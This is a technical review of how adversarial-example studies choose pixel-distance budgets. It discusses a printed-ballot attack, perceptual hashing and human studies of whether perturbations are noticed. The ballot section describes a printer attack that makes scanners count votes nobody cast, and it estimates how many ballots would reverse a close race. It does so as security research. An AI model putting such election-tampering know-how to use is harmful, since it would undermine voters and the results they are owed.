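A budget under one distance has no exact equivalent under another, so the choice of distance has to depend on what an attacker can alter and what would reveal the alteration. Carlini and Wagner attacked networks under Hamming, Euclidean and Chebyshev limits and declined to say which is best. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for Chebyshev, Papernot and colleagues for Hamming, and Chen and colleagues for Manhattan, but each argument holds only for some attackers.

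### Faint changes across the whole image

A Chebyshev budget suits an attacker who can edit the whole image file but must not leave any spot looking wrong. The budget caps the change to each channel value separately, so changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

Goodfellow and colleagues base their argument on the precision of stored pixels. Rounding to 8 bits can change every value by up to half a level, which is exactly the kind of change a Chebyshev ball describes.

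This supports the shape of the ball much better than it supports the budgets in use. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is sixteen times the rounding error, and the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed on digits is about 64 levels, so the rounding in stored images is no reason to treat such changes as negligible.

Keeping perturbations close to the storage limit doesn't make a classifier safe either. In what Carlini and Wagner call an extreme example, they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes the pixel by one full level, so neither saving the file nor rounding the input to 8 bits removes it.

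The main weakness of the Chebyshev distance is that it applies the same cap to every pixel. A change of eight levels might be invisible in grass but noticeable in a clear sky. A single dead pixel that changes from black to white exceeds every budget below 1, although few viewers would care.

### A few pixels, stickers and combined limits

The Hamming distance fits a threat that can change only a few pixels but can change them by any amount, such as faulty sensor elements, specks on a scanner's glass or tampering with a few bytes of a file. Papernot and colleagues' preference for counting pixels makes sense in these cases. It makes less sense when an attacker can rewrite the whole file, since that person can also change every pixel a little. Even a change to very few pixels can be easy to see, as with one white dot on a black background.

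A tester can make the dots less visible by limiting both the number of changed pixels and the change to each one. Together, the two limits bound all four distances. For example, changing at most 20 greyscale pixels by at most 64/255 each keeps the Manhattan distance to about 5.0 and the Euclidean distance to about 1.12. The attacker can use only images that satisfy both limits, so a classifier's true robustness is at least as high under the combined limit as under either limit alone. The combination suits a threat in which the attacker can change only a few pixels and the changes must pass for dust or poor printing.

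A sticker on a road sign is a Hamming-type change because it replaces the pixels it covers with whatever the attacker printed and leaves the rest alone, but those pixels must lie together in a fixed shape. On a 32-by-32 image, a 5-by-5 patch covers 25 pixels and can sit in 784 positions. An attacker who may pick any 25 pixels has about $10^{50}$ choices. A proof that a classifier withstands every change to 25 pixels therefore applies to every such patch, but a classifier that fails against 25 scattered pixels may still withstand all the patches.

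For larger stickers, a count of changed pixels is useless because it ignores where the pixels are. A 50-by-50 patch covers 5% of a 224-by-224 photograph, and an attacker who could change any 2,500 pixels could do far more than one limited to a sticker. It is better to test patches directly, with their shape fixed and their position free. The budget should also be a share of the object's area rather than a number of pixels, because a sticker covers a quarter as many pixels when the camera is twice as far away.

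### Totals that an attacker can spread or concentrate

A Euclidean budget limits the sum of squared changes, which engineers call the energy of a signal, but not where the changes occur. This suits random noise, because independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in $n$ channel values has a Euclidean size close to $s\sqrt{n}$ regardless of its pattern. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, has a size of roughly 0.55, slightly above the usual budget of 0.5. Euclidean distance is a reasonable default when the tester has no reason to expect either concentrated or spread-out changes. Otherwise it is a poor choice, because the same budget allows both large changes to a few pixels and small changes to all of them.

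Chen and colleagues make two claims for the Manhattan distance. One is that it accounts for the "total variation" in the perturbation, by which they mean the sum of the absolute changes. This sum doesn't depend on where the changes are, unlike total variation in its usual image-processing sense, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

They also claim that limiting this sum encourages sparse changes, and their measurements support this. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack needed an average Manhattan distance of 232.2, a Euclidean distance of 0.705 and a Chebyshev distance of 0.03. The version of Chen and colleagues' attack that picks the smallest Manhattan distance reduced that distance to 40.9, but raised the Euclidean distance to 1.598 and the Chebyshev distance to 0.293. The squared ratio of Manhattan to Euclidean distance, a rough estimate of how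 many values changed substantially, fell from about 108,000 to about 650. Sparsity isn't guaranteed, however, and Puccetti and colleagues list an elastic-net picture whose changes are far from sparse.

Chen and colleagues conclude that Euclidean and Chebyshev distances are insufficient for evaluating robustness, because their attack fooled the networks on every image even though its changes were large by both measures. However, the largest change, 0.293, is far outside a Chebyshev budget of 4/255, so a classifier can validly pass a test at 4/255 and still fail against sparse, strong changes. This matters only if an attacker can make such changes without being noticed.

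A limit on Manhattan distance fits best when the attacker has a fixed amount of some resource, such as toner, to distribute across the image. Darkening one printed pixel completely takes roughly as much toner as darkening ten pixels by a tenth each.

### Printed ballots

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, compared the distances on a threat of this kind. Their classifiers label the bubble next to a candidate's name as blank or filled. The attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and controls a ballot printer, which adds faint noise to the favoured candidate's blank bubble. If the attack works, the system counts a vote that nobody cast, and the voter sees nothing odd on the ballot.

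They tested four kinds of classifier on grey images of 40 by 50 pixels:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler type of classifier, with 2,001 adjustable parameters
- ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 568,033
- VGG-16, a larger convolutional network with 14.7 million
- CaiT, a transformer with 56.7 million

Versions trained only on blank and filled bubbles scored below 93% when the test included ticks, crosses and pen rests. Versions also trained on those marks scored between 97.8% and 99.7%, and only these went on to the printing tests.

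The attacks started from 1,000 correctly classified images, half of them blank bubbles and half filled. Three attacks each limited a different distance (Chebyshev, Manhattan or Euclidean), and a fourth limited the number of changed pixels. Of the other two, one changed up to 20 pixels and capped the change to each, and the other combined a pixel limit with a "σ-map", a term Kamal and colleagues don't define. With six budgets per attack, the experiment produced 144,000 altered bubbles. Kamal and colleagues printed all of them on an office laser printer, scanned the sheets, and cleaned the scans with a denoising network before classifying them.

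Six election security experts then looked at printed examples and chose, for each attack and classifier, a noise level they considered imperceptible. The study adopted the most common choice for each attack across all four classifiers: 16/255 for Chebyshev, 20 for Manhattan, 2 for Euclidean, one pixel for Hamming, a cap of 64/255 for the 20-pixel attack, and one pixel for the σ-map attack. The table gives robust accuracy at these limits, first on digital images and then after printing and scanning. For comparison, the second column gives the accuracy on printed bubbles without any attack.

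| Classifier | No attack, printed | Chebyshev 16/255 | Manhattan 20 | Euclidean 2 | One pixel | 20 pixels, cap 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.977 | 0.500 / 0.583 | 0.500 / 0.603 | 0.500 / 0.552 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.960 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.976 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.971 | 0.000 / 0.989 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.500 / 1.000 |
| VGG-16 | 0.972 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.500 / 0.708 | 0.000 / 0.946 | 0.889 / 1.000 | 0.537 / 1.000 |
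| CaiT | 0.994 | 0.500 / 0.540 | 0.499 / 0.501 | 0.498 / 0.503 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.919 |

A value near 0.5 often means that the classifier misread every blank bubble as filled while still reading the filled ones correctly, which is complete success for this attacker.

Printing the images changed which attacks were most effective. On ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the Chebyshev attack worked on every digital image but on none of the printed ones. The σ-map attack cut both networks' accuracy to between 0.5 and 0.56 on digital images, but every classifier's accuracy was at least 0.963 on printed ones. Kamal and colleagues conclude that Manhattan attacks are the most effective in print on three of the four classifiers, and Euclidean attacks are the most effective on the SVM.

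The table supports this only in part. Manhattan has a clear lead on VGG-16, but on CaiT it beats Euclidean by only two images in 1,000. On ResNet-20, Manhattan's 0.971 is barely below the 0.976 for bubbles without any attack, so the attack may have had no effect.

The pooled limits also favoured Manhattan. Of the experts' 24 Manhattan choices, 11 were 20, the adopted limit, and the other 13 were lower. For Euclidean, only 3 of the 24 choices were below the adopted limit of 2, and 10 were above it. Kamal and colleagues defend the most common values as cautious because the averages are higher, but the Manhattan average is lower, at 12.25.

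The mismatch is worst for CaiT. The six experts all chose a Chebyshev limit of 4/255 or 8/255 and a Manhattan limit of 2 or 4, so the results in the table come from noise that they had all rejected. At a Chebyshev limit of 8/255, CaiT's printed accuracy was 0.970, so the attack barely worked. At a Manhattan limit of 4, it was 0.746, which would mean that about half of the blank bubbles were misclassified if all the errors were on blank bubbles. The experts' Euclidean limits ranged from 1 to 4, and printed accuracy was 0.813 at a limit of 1 and 0.500 at 3. These results still support the broader finding that Manhattan and Euclidean attacks on CaiT work after printing at levels that experts accept, while Chebyshev attacks mostly don't.

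We can conclude little about sparse changes in general from the failure of the Hamming attack. Any change to one grey pixel has a Manhattan and a Euclidean distance of at most 1, so it also fits the budgets of 20 and 2, and a perfect attack under either of those budgets would do at least as well. The comparison is fairer with 20 pixels and no cap on how much each can change, because the Manhattan distance is then at most 20. Printed accuracy under that attack fell to 0.594 on VGG-16 and 0.644 on ResNet-20, well below the figures for the Manhattan attack. Strong dots evidently survive a laser printer, but people see them, and no expert accepted more than ten. Capping the dots at 64/255 hides them better, but printed accuracy on both networks then returned to 1.000.

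It isn't clear why some patterns survive better than others. Kamal and colleagues used three measures of how closely the printed noise matched the digital noise, but none predicted which attacks would work. The one-pixel attack had the closest match on two of the measures but was ineffective.

An attack's effect on an election depends on this survival rate. Kamal and colleagues also derive how many ballots an attacker must alter to reverse a result, given the size of the electorate and the expected result. Suppose 100,000 people vote, 49% for one candidate and 48% for the other, and 3% leave the race blank. Their formula gives about 2,900 altered ballots for a 95% chance of reversing the result. It assumes that officials discard ballots with two marks and that every altered blank bubble registers as a vote, but on ResNet-20, at the adopted limits, hardly any would.

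### Hashes that test a distance

A platform that wants to recognise copies of banned pictures without storing the pictures themselves can store a short code, or hash, of each one and compare codes. Microsoft, Meta and Apple have used *perceptual hashes*, which usually give similar codes to pictures that look alike. Because this does not always hold, an attacker can alter a picture slightly until its code no longer matches.

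A *property-preserving hash* offers a firmer guarantee. A program can use two codes to compute, with a negligible chance of error, whether the originals have a given property, such as lying within a certain distance of each other. Earlier designs tested the Hamming distance. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) presents the first design for a form of the Manhattan distance.

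They accept Hamming distance for pure black-and-white images, where a pixel can only flip. They use another distance for ordinary images because many attacks on those images keep the Euclidean distance small, and researchers also use Euclidean distance to measure visual similarity. A Hamming limit does not help against such attacks when they change the whole picture slightly. The Manhattan distance serves as a loose substitute for the Euclidean distance. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it can be up to 388 times as large.

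The method turns an image with whole-number values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into a polynomial,

$$\sigma_x(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i z)^{x_i},$$

where each position has its own random number $a_i$ and all arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than $n$. The hash keeps only the first $t+1$ coefficients, where $t$ is the distance limit. Dividing one image's polynomial by another's cancels every factor they share. What remains is one factor for each level of brightening and one for each level of darkening. Between (2, 1, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 1, 4), for instance, there are two levels of brightening and one of darkening, and the Manhattan distance is their sum, 3. The comparison program recovers both counts from the shortened polynomials if they are small enough.

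The program checks brightening and darkening separately, and in the experiments each is limited to about half of $t$. A change that only brightens therefore fails the test at half the Manhattan distance that a balanced change may reach. Two images within both limits always match, even if the attacker knows the hash function, but images outside the limits can also match. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, Asghar and colleagues estimate the chance of an accidental false match at less than $2^{-51}$. They base this estimate on simulations rather than a proof, and they don't rule out deliberately constructed false matches. Anyone who runs the comparison and knows the numbers $a_i$ may also be able to work out the difference at every pixel, so Asghar and colleagues advise keeping those numbers off the server.

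Their tests on 9,459 photographs show how hard it is to set the limit. The largest $t$ without false matches was about 325,000 brightness levels. Half of that, spread over 150,528 channel values, is about 1.1 levels each. Brightening the whole picture by two levels, which nobody would notice, is enough to escape. Raising $t$ to 2,000,000 keeps false matches under 2%, but 2% of all pairs of these photographs is nearly 900,000.

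Brightness changes are a problem at any setting. Making pictures 25% brighter produced a one-sided total more than twice that of a strong attack (1.91% of the maximum against 0.82%). Yet the brighter pictures scored 0.026 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, while the attacked ones scored 0.449. Values below 0.2 generally indicate similar pictures.

By Asghar and colleagues' formula, a code at $t$ = 325,000 takes about 5.6 million bits, more than four times as many as the image itself. Splitting the image into 1,000 blocks reduces the work, but comparing two images still takes about 13 seconds. The guarantee holds, but for now it requires long codes and slow comparisons, and it applies to a distance that fits the problem poorly.

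### From threat to distance

| What the attacker can do | Distance to use | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a whole image file, as long as no spot looks wrong | Chebyshev | Smooth areas, where faint changes show most |
| Alter a few pixels without limit, as with sensor faults or tampered bytes | Hamming | Whether the count means pixels or channel values |
| Alter a few pixels that must also stay faint | Hamming with a Chebyshev cap | Each limit alone, to see which one protects the classifier |
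| Put a sticker on an object | Hamming with a fixed shape and free position | Size as a share of the object, viewing angle and lighting |
| Add noise of limited energy, spread or concentrated | Euclidean | A few strong specks and a faint haze, as two separate cases |
| Spend a limited total, such as toner | Manhattan | How many pixels the attack really changes |
| Print an image that a machine will scan | Manhattan and Euclidean | Results after real printing, with limits set for each classifier |
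| Disguise a copy of a known picture | Manhattan, if a hash must guarantee the match | Brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation |
| Brighten, rotate or crop the picture | None of the four | The range of each transformation, such as degrees of rotation |
| Unknown | Several, with a separate result for each | Whether one weak result undermines the overall claim |

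## Testing whether people notice the change

Whether a change is visible depends on the viewer, the picture and the screen, so researchers have to show people altered pictures and record what they see. The ballot experts did this informally when they picked limits from printed examples, while other experiments follow stricter procedures. To compare results across experiments, we need to know how often a participant who saw nothing would guess the right answer.

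### Measuring visibility, and the role of chance

The *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change that a person detects. One way to measure it is to give a participant a control that makes a change stronger or weaker and record the setting at which they first report a difference. That setting is the threshold for that person, picture and kind of change. Participants have no right answer to guess, so the method has no chance level. However, a cautious participant who waits until the change is obvious gets a higher threshold than an eager one with equally good eyesight.

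In a *forced choice*, participants see the original and the altered picture and must say which is altered. Someone who sees nothing is right half the time, so a score of 50% means the change is invisible. If people see a share $s$ of the changes and guess on the rest, they score $s + (1-s)/2$ on average. A score of 75% therefore means they saw half of the changes.

Experimenters can also show a single picture and ask whether it has been altered. This is closer to real inspection, where the inspector rarely has the original. They then have to consider the detection rate together with the *false-alarm rate*, the share of unaltered pictures that people call altered, because a participant who always answers "altered" detects every change. If four pictures in five are altered, that participant also gets 80% of all answers right.

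### Do people judge by one of the four distances?

Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested this directly in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). They had surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used one of these distances or a closely related one. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the distance matched human sight well, and the rest gave no reason.

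If people judged changes by Euclidean distance, each picture would have a threshold distance at which any change became noticeable, whatever its pattern. To test this, an experimenter can add two different patterns to the same picture, strengthening each until it is just noticeable. If the two changed pictures are at different Euclidean distances from the original, people are not judging by Euclidean distance. The experimenter doesn't need to know the threshold in advance.

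Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and prepared ten patterns of change for each. Eight of the patterns shift 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 channel values by the same number of brightness levels. Dark values become brighter and bright values darker, so a shift of up to 128 levels never takes a value outside the allowed range. Some patterns change only red and others all three colours, and the changed pixels may be scattered, packed into a central box or placed around the animal's eyes.

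The other two patterns are noise from attacks on Inception v3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves nearly every value up or down by the same amount in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants pressed one arrow key to strengthen the change to a picture and another to weaken it, and submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original at any time, or give up if they saw no difference at 128 levels. Four of the 34 trials were checks in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who submitted before step 18 or after step 22 on any of these checks, which left 42 people.

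Sen and colleagues compared patterns in pairs using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap, at any distance, between the shares of participants who had noticed each pattern at or below that distance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both patterns had the same distribution of thresholds. The test can include people who gave up, since their threshold must lie above 128 levels. With nine tests in the paper, keeping the overall error rate to 1% requires a p-value below about 0.001 in each.

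All three norms failed. On the 0-to-1 scale, these were the results:

- **Manhattan:** on the panda, the median participant noticed FGSM noise at a distance of 4,190 but scattered coloured dots at 35 (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁹).
- **Euclidean:** on the macaw, the medians were 4.1 for PGD noise and 17.3 for a shift of the whole picture (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁶).
- **Chebyshev:** on the cat, they were 0.137 for a box of 8 by 12 pixels and 0.047 for one of 101 by 101 (p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁴).

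Sen and colleagues rejected the Hamming distance without a statistical test. That measure predicts that changing a given set of pixels is visible either at every strength or at none. But participants noticed each of the larger patterns only once the change was strong enough, even though the number of changed pixels stayed the same.

Sen and colleagues give medians for five of the panda patterns, and these medians can be converted into all four distances. The FGSM row is approximate because it comes from dividing the total change by the number of values.

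| Change to the panda | Levels per value when noticed | Hamming (pixels) | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 57.5 | 288 | 65 | 3.8 | 0.225 |
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 31 | 96 | 35 | 2.1 | 0.122 |
| Central box of 101 by 101 | 6 | 10,201 | 720 | 4.1 | 0.024 |
| Whole picture | 9.5 | 89,401 | 9,992 | 19.3 | 0.037 |
| FGSM noise | about 4 | about 89,000 | 4,190 | 8.1 | 0.016 |

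None of the four distances matches human sight. If one did, all five values in its column would be equal, but the largest is about 930 times the smallest for Hamming, 285 times for Manhattan, 14 times for Chebyshev and 9 times for Euclidean.

The first two rows also rule out every other p-norm. Both patterns change 288 channel values by equal amounts, so if a p-norm determined what people notice, both would have the same threshold. On the cat, the median threshold for 288 red values was 62 levels when they were scattered and 37 when they were around the eyes, where people tend to look (p = 1 × 10⁻⁵).

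At 8 levels, changing only the box is a smaller change than changing the whole picture by Hamming, Manhattan and Euclidean distance, and an equal one by Chebyshev distance. Yet the median participant would notice the change to the box and miss the change to the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the panda's black and white fur made the edge of the box stand out.

They also found that the p-norm with $p$ = 3 varied least across all the pictures people had called just noticeable. For the five panda patterns, its largest value is about 3.3 times its smallest, so it varies clearly less than the other distances but is still far from constant. The ranking depends on which patterns the experiment included, and the calculation left out everyone who gave up.

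### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment used only three photographs, and Sen and colleagues seem to have picked some comparisons because the medians looked far apart. Ten patterns on three photographs allow 135 comparisons, but the researchers corrected for only nine. The three results against Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev would easily remain significant after a correction for all 135, but the comparison of red and coloured dots on the panda, with a p-value of 0.0002, would not be significant at the 1% level.

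Participants watched the change grow and could flip back to the original, which probably made them more sensitive than someone who sees only the altered picture. They also used their own screens, so brightness and viewing distance varied. Because the same people viewed every pattern, these conditions affect the size of the thresholds more than the finding that thresholds differ between patterns.

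The results show that none of the distances exactly matches human sight, but a distance can still be useful as a cautious limit. A tester could set a Chebyshev budget below the lowest threshold for any pattern, but this would also exclude many changes nobody would notice. For example, many participants saw nothing when a single red value changed by 128 levels, 16 times the usual budget of 8/255. The lowest threshold is hard to find because the experiment covered only ten of an enormous number of patterns, and half of the participants noticed each change below the median threshold.

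### Two tests of Chebyshev budgets

Two studies tested fixed Chebyshev budgets instead of looking for thresholds. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) showed photographs of birds to 330 people recruited online. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) showed photographs of faces to 26 volunteers. Its perturbations were meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face, not to fool a classifier.

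| | Redgrave and Czajka | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Birds, 224 by 224 pixels | Faces, high resolution |
| On the screen | One picture | Original and altered picture side by side |
| Possible answers | Perturbed or not | First, second, or both the same |
| Score of someone who sees nothing | 0 to 100% of altered pictures detected, depending on habit | 0 to 50% correct, depending on habit |
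| At 4/255 | Detected by a majority | 35.0% correct |
| At 8/255 | Detected more than 80% of the time | 60.8% correct |
| At 16/255 | Not tested | 88.3% correct |

Each of Redgrave and Czajka's participants judged 50 pictures, which were ten photographs in five versions: the original and one each at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They had first seen examples at 8/255 and 1/255, so they knew what to look for. Seeing five versions of the same photograph may also have helped them notice the changes.

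The result at 8/255 is unlikely to come from a habit of answering "perturbed", because people almost always missed the faintest perturbations. Such a habit could produce a high detection rate, since 40 of the 50 pictures were altered. Redgrave and Czajka also plot the rate for unaltered pictures, which is the right baseline for judging the detection rates.

Xu and colleagues collected 780 judgements at each budget. They describe 35% correct at 4/255 as chance level because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "both the same" was always wrong. A participant who saw no difference and said so would score 0%, while one who always picked a side would score about 50%. The one-third chance level applies only to someone who picks the three answers equally often.

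We can still work out what the scores allow. Let $s$ be the share of changes that people saw and $q$ the share of unseen changes for which they answered "both the same". If they guessed a side for the rest, the share of correct answers is

$$s + (1-s)\,\frac{1-q}{2}.$$

At 4/255, the score of 35% is consistent with people seeing anywhere from none of the changes ($q$ = 0.3) to 35% of them ($q$ = 1). At 8/255, people saw between 22% and 61% of the changes, and at 16/255 between 77% and 88%. The 4/255 result therefore shows that people missed most of the perturbations, but not that the perturbations were invisible.

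Xu and colleagues support their reading with z-scores, which express how easily people tell two things apart, and report −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23 for the three budgets. These scores add little, because converting the percentages directly gives almost the same values (−0.39, 0.27 and 1.19). Also, a z-score of zero corresponds to 50% correct, which is chance level in a test with two answers rather than three.

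People did worse with the faces than with the birds, even though having the original next to the altered picture should make the task easier. The two studies differed in their pictures, resolutions, attacks and preparation of participants, so we can't tell which caused the gap. Sen and colleagues' data are closer to the bird study, since the median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda at about 4 levels. All of this evidence suggests that people looking for a change of 8/255 will often find it.

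Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks and that smaller ones deserve more attention. Their tests of classifiers support the second point. A ResNet-50 network trained in the ordinary way labelled 73.7% of the unaltered bird pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was only 0.15% at 1/255, a level of change that people almost never notice.

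### What the thresholds imply for the other budgets

The bird and face studies tested only Chebyshev budgets. The panda thresholds give a rough check for the other distances, once the budgets are scaled up to the size of the photograph. Going from 32 by 32 to 299 by 299 pixels multiplies a Euclidean budget by 9.3 and a Manhattan budget by 87, so the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 (Euclidean) and 12 (Manhattan) become about 4.7 and 1,050.

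Both scaled budgets allow the scattered dots and the central box at strengths that the median participant noticed. For the coloured dots, the Manhattan budget is 30 times the threshold, although the box constraint would keep the dots from reaching it. Both budgets also exclude FGSM noise and the change to the whole picture at strengths well below what people would notice. Manhattan and Euclidean budgets of this size are therefore too loose for concentrated changes and stricter than necessary for spread-out ones, at least on this picture.

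A Hamming budget of 96 pixels would let each of the 96 coloured dots change by up to 255 levels, but the median participant noticed the dots when they changed by 31 levels.

### Why the same change shows in the sky and hides in the grass

Texture makes added noise harder to see, an effect called *masking*. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels may differ by only one or two levels, so noise of 8 levels creates a visible grain. In grass, neighbouring pixels already differ by dozens of levels, so the same noise changes the pattern little.

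*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compares two perturbations of a photograph of an ox. One has a Chebyshev limit and makes the network label the photograph "traffic light", but it visibly distorts the smooth sky. The other changes only a small subset of pixels, and the grass hides its effects.

The pictures illustrate masking but don't test it, because the two perturbations differ in type as well as location. They also show why one might prefer a Hamming budget to a Chebyshev budget for a picture with a lot of texture. But the advantage comes from where the changed pixels are, which none of the four distances measures.

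### SSIM and LPIPS

Some computed measures do take the surroundings of a pixel into account. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares two pictures one small window at a time and averages the results. A value of 1 means that the pictures are identical. For a window $x$ of the original and the matching window $x'$ of the altered picture, Sen and colleagues give it as

$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}.$$

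$\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its values and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance of the two windows, which is high when both get brighter and darker in the same places. The three fractions compare brightness, contrast and structure. The constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ keep the fractions stable when a window is almost black or uniform.

Random noise of 8 levels shows how the formula captures masking. The noise barely changes the average brightness, so the first fraction stays near 1. It adds 64 to the variance of the window and leaves the covariance at about $\sigma_x^2$. With the usual choice of $C_3 = C_2/2$, the other two fractions then multiply to

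$$\frac{2\sigma_x^2 + C_2}{2\sigma_x^2 + 64 + C_2},$$

where $C_2$ is usually about 58.5 for values from 0 to 255. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 1 level, this gives 0.49. In grass with a standard deviation of 40 levels, it gives 0.98. All four distances are the same in both places.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares pictures using a trained neural network. *GigaBench* (2026), a benchmark for compressing and enlarging very large images, defines it as a learned distance, calibrated on human judgements, between "deep features", the values that the network computes internally. A program runs both pictures through the network, measures how much their features differ at each place and averages the differences, so identical pictures score 0. The common version uses features from five layers of a network called AlexNet. *UI-LIC* (2026), a toolkit for testing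 image compression, notes that the lower layers respond roughly to edges and fine texture, and the higher ones to broader shapes and content.

Neither kind of measure is a substitute for asking people. Sen and colleagues tested SSIM on the panda and found that shifts of the whole picture and FGSM noise became noticeable at different SSIM values (p = 1 × 10⁻⁹). They didn't test LPIPS, but they tried a simpler distance between features in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. On the macaw, just-noticeable PGD noise had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. The PGD noise had been designed to disturb that same network, so it produced a large feature distance even when people could barely see it.

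### Perturbations of 8/255 beside everyday image processing

SSIM and LPIPS are still useful for comparing an attack with ordinary handling of the same pictures. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, which studies systems that answer questions about pictures. They compared an attack with a Chebyshev budget of 8/255 to saving the picture as a JPEG at quality 95, which is nearly lossless, and to cropping it by two pixels and then resizing it.

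*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports SSIM and LPIPS for a large set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated images. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) reports both measures for perturbations that protect photographs of faces from use in training.

| Change | SSIM (1 = identical) | LPIPS (0 = identical) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 0.967 | 0.006 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
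| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.696 | 0.074 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.892 | 0.067 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Attack at 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Attack at 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Protection of faces at 8/255 | 0.917 | 0.161 | *Unlearnable Faces* |

By LPIPS, the attack on the question-answering systems changes a picture about eleven times as much as the JPEG file does and slightly less than the crop. By SSIM, the crop is by far the larger change, because it shifts edges slightly within the picture and so lowers the match between corresponding windows. A viewer without the original would hardly notice such a shift, but might notice grain in a clear sky. A better score than the crop is therefore weak evidence that an attack is invisible.

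Khanmohammadi and colleagues' altered pictures also varied widely around the averages, with SSIM as low as 0.666 and LPIPS as high as 0.385. The researchers report that people can see the perturbation in a minority of the pictures on close inspection, and they do not claim it is invisible.

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call their perturbations imperceptible because SSIM and LPIPS measure how much a picture has changed, and a small measured change doesn't prove that people can't see it. Of their three budgets, 8/255 gives the least distortion, and they describe the changes at 16/255 and 32/255 as clearly measurable.

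*Unlearnable Faces* still calls all the perturbations it compares imperceptible when the pictures are viewed at their original size. One of them, made under a Euclidean budget, changes some values by almost 44 levels. The paper's own method gets the best SSIM of the three 8/255 rows in the table but the worst LPIPS, so the two computed measures give conflicting results on how much the faces changed.

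LPIPS may be particularly unreliable for faces. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), a study of attacks on hidden marks in images, found considerable distortion in a face at an LPIPS of about 0.15, just below the 0.161 in the table. This was seen in only a few selected pictures, and the kind of distortion was different. But both values are below 0.2, the limit Asghar and colleagues used as a general sign that pictures are similar, so the faces still need to be shown to people even when the score is low.

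## Testing whether the image still shows the same thing

A viewer may notice grain in a photograph of a horse and still recognize the horse, so testing whether people notice a change can't establish whether it alters what the picture shows. Experimenters have to ask people to label the altered picture and compare their answers with the original picture's label.

The same perturbation budget can include some images that no longer show the same thing and leave some harmless changes far outside it.

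### Same distance, different content

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the first failure for the Hamming, Euclidean and Chebyshev distances. For each distance, they made two sets of altered pictures meant to fool a neural network, both about equally far from the originals. The faithful set was meant to look as much like the originals as possible, and the distorted set as little like them as possible. Separate groups of online participants labelled the originals, the faithful set and the distorted set.

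The Hamming study used 75 MNIST digits. For the faithful set, the researchers ran the saliency-map attack by Papernot and colleagues, which succeeded on 68 digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average, or about 38. For the distorted set, a team member edited the digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. This person tried to make both people and the network misclassify each digit with as few changed pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35.

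The other two studies each used 100 CIFAR-10 images and used SSIM to steer the attacks. For the Euclidean distance, the attack started from an image with either a high or a low SSIM to the original, and the researchers rescaled the perturbation to a size of exactly 6 after every step. For the Chebyshev distance, they used projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.1 and raised or lowered the SSIM after each step.

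| | Hamming, about 35 to 38 pixels | Euclidean 6 | Chebyshev 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Participants | 201 | 99 | 99 |
| Correct on the originals | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Correct on the faithful set | 97% | 89% | 79% |
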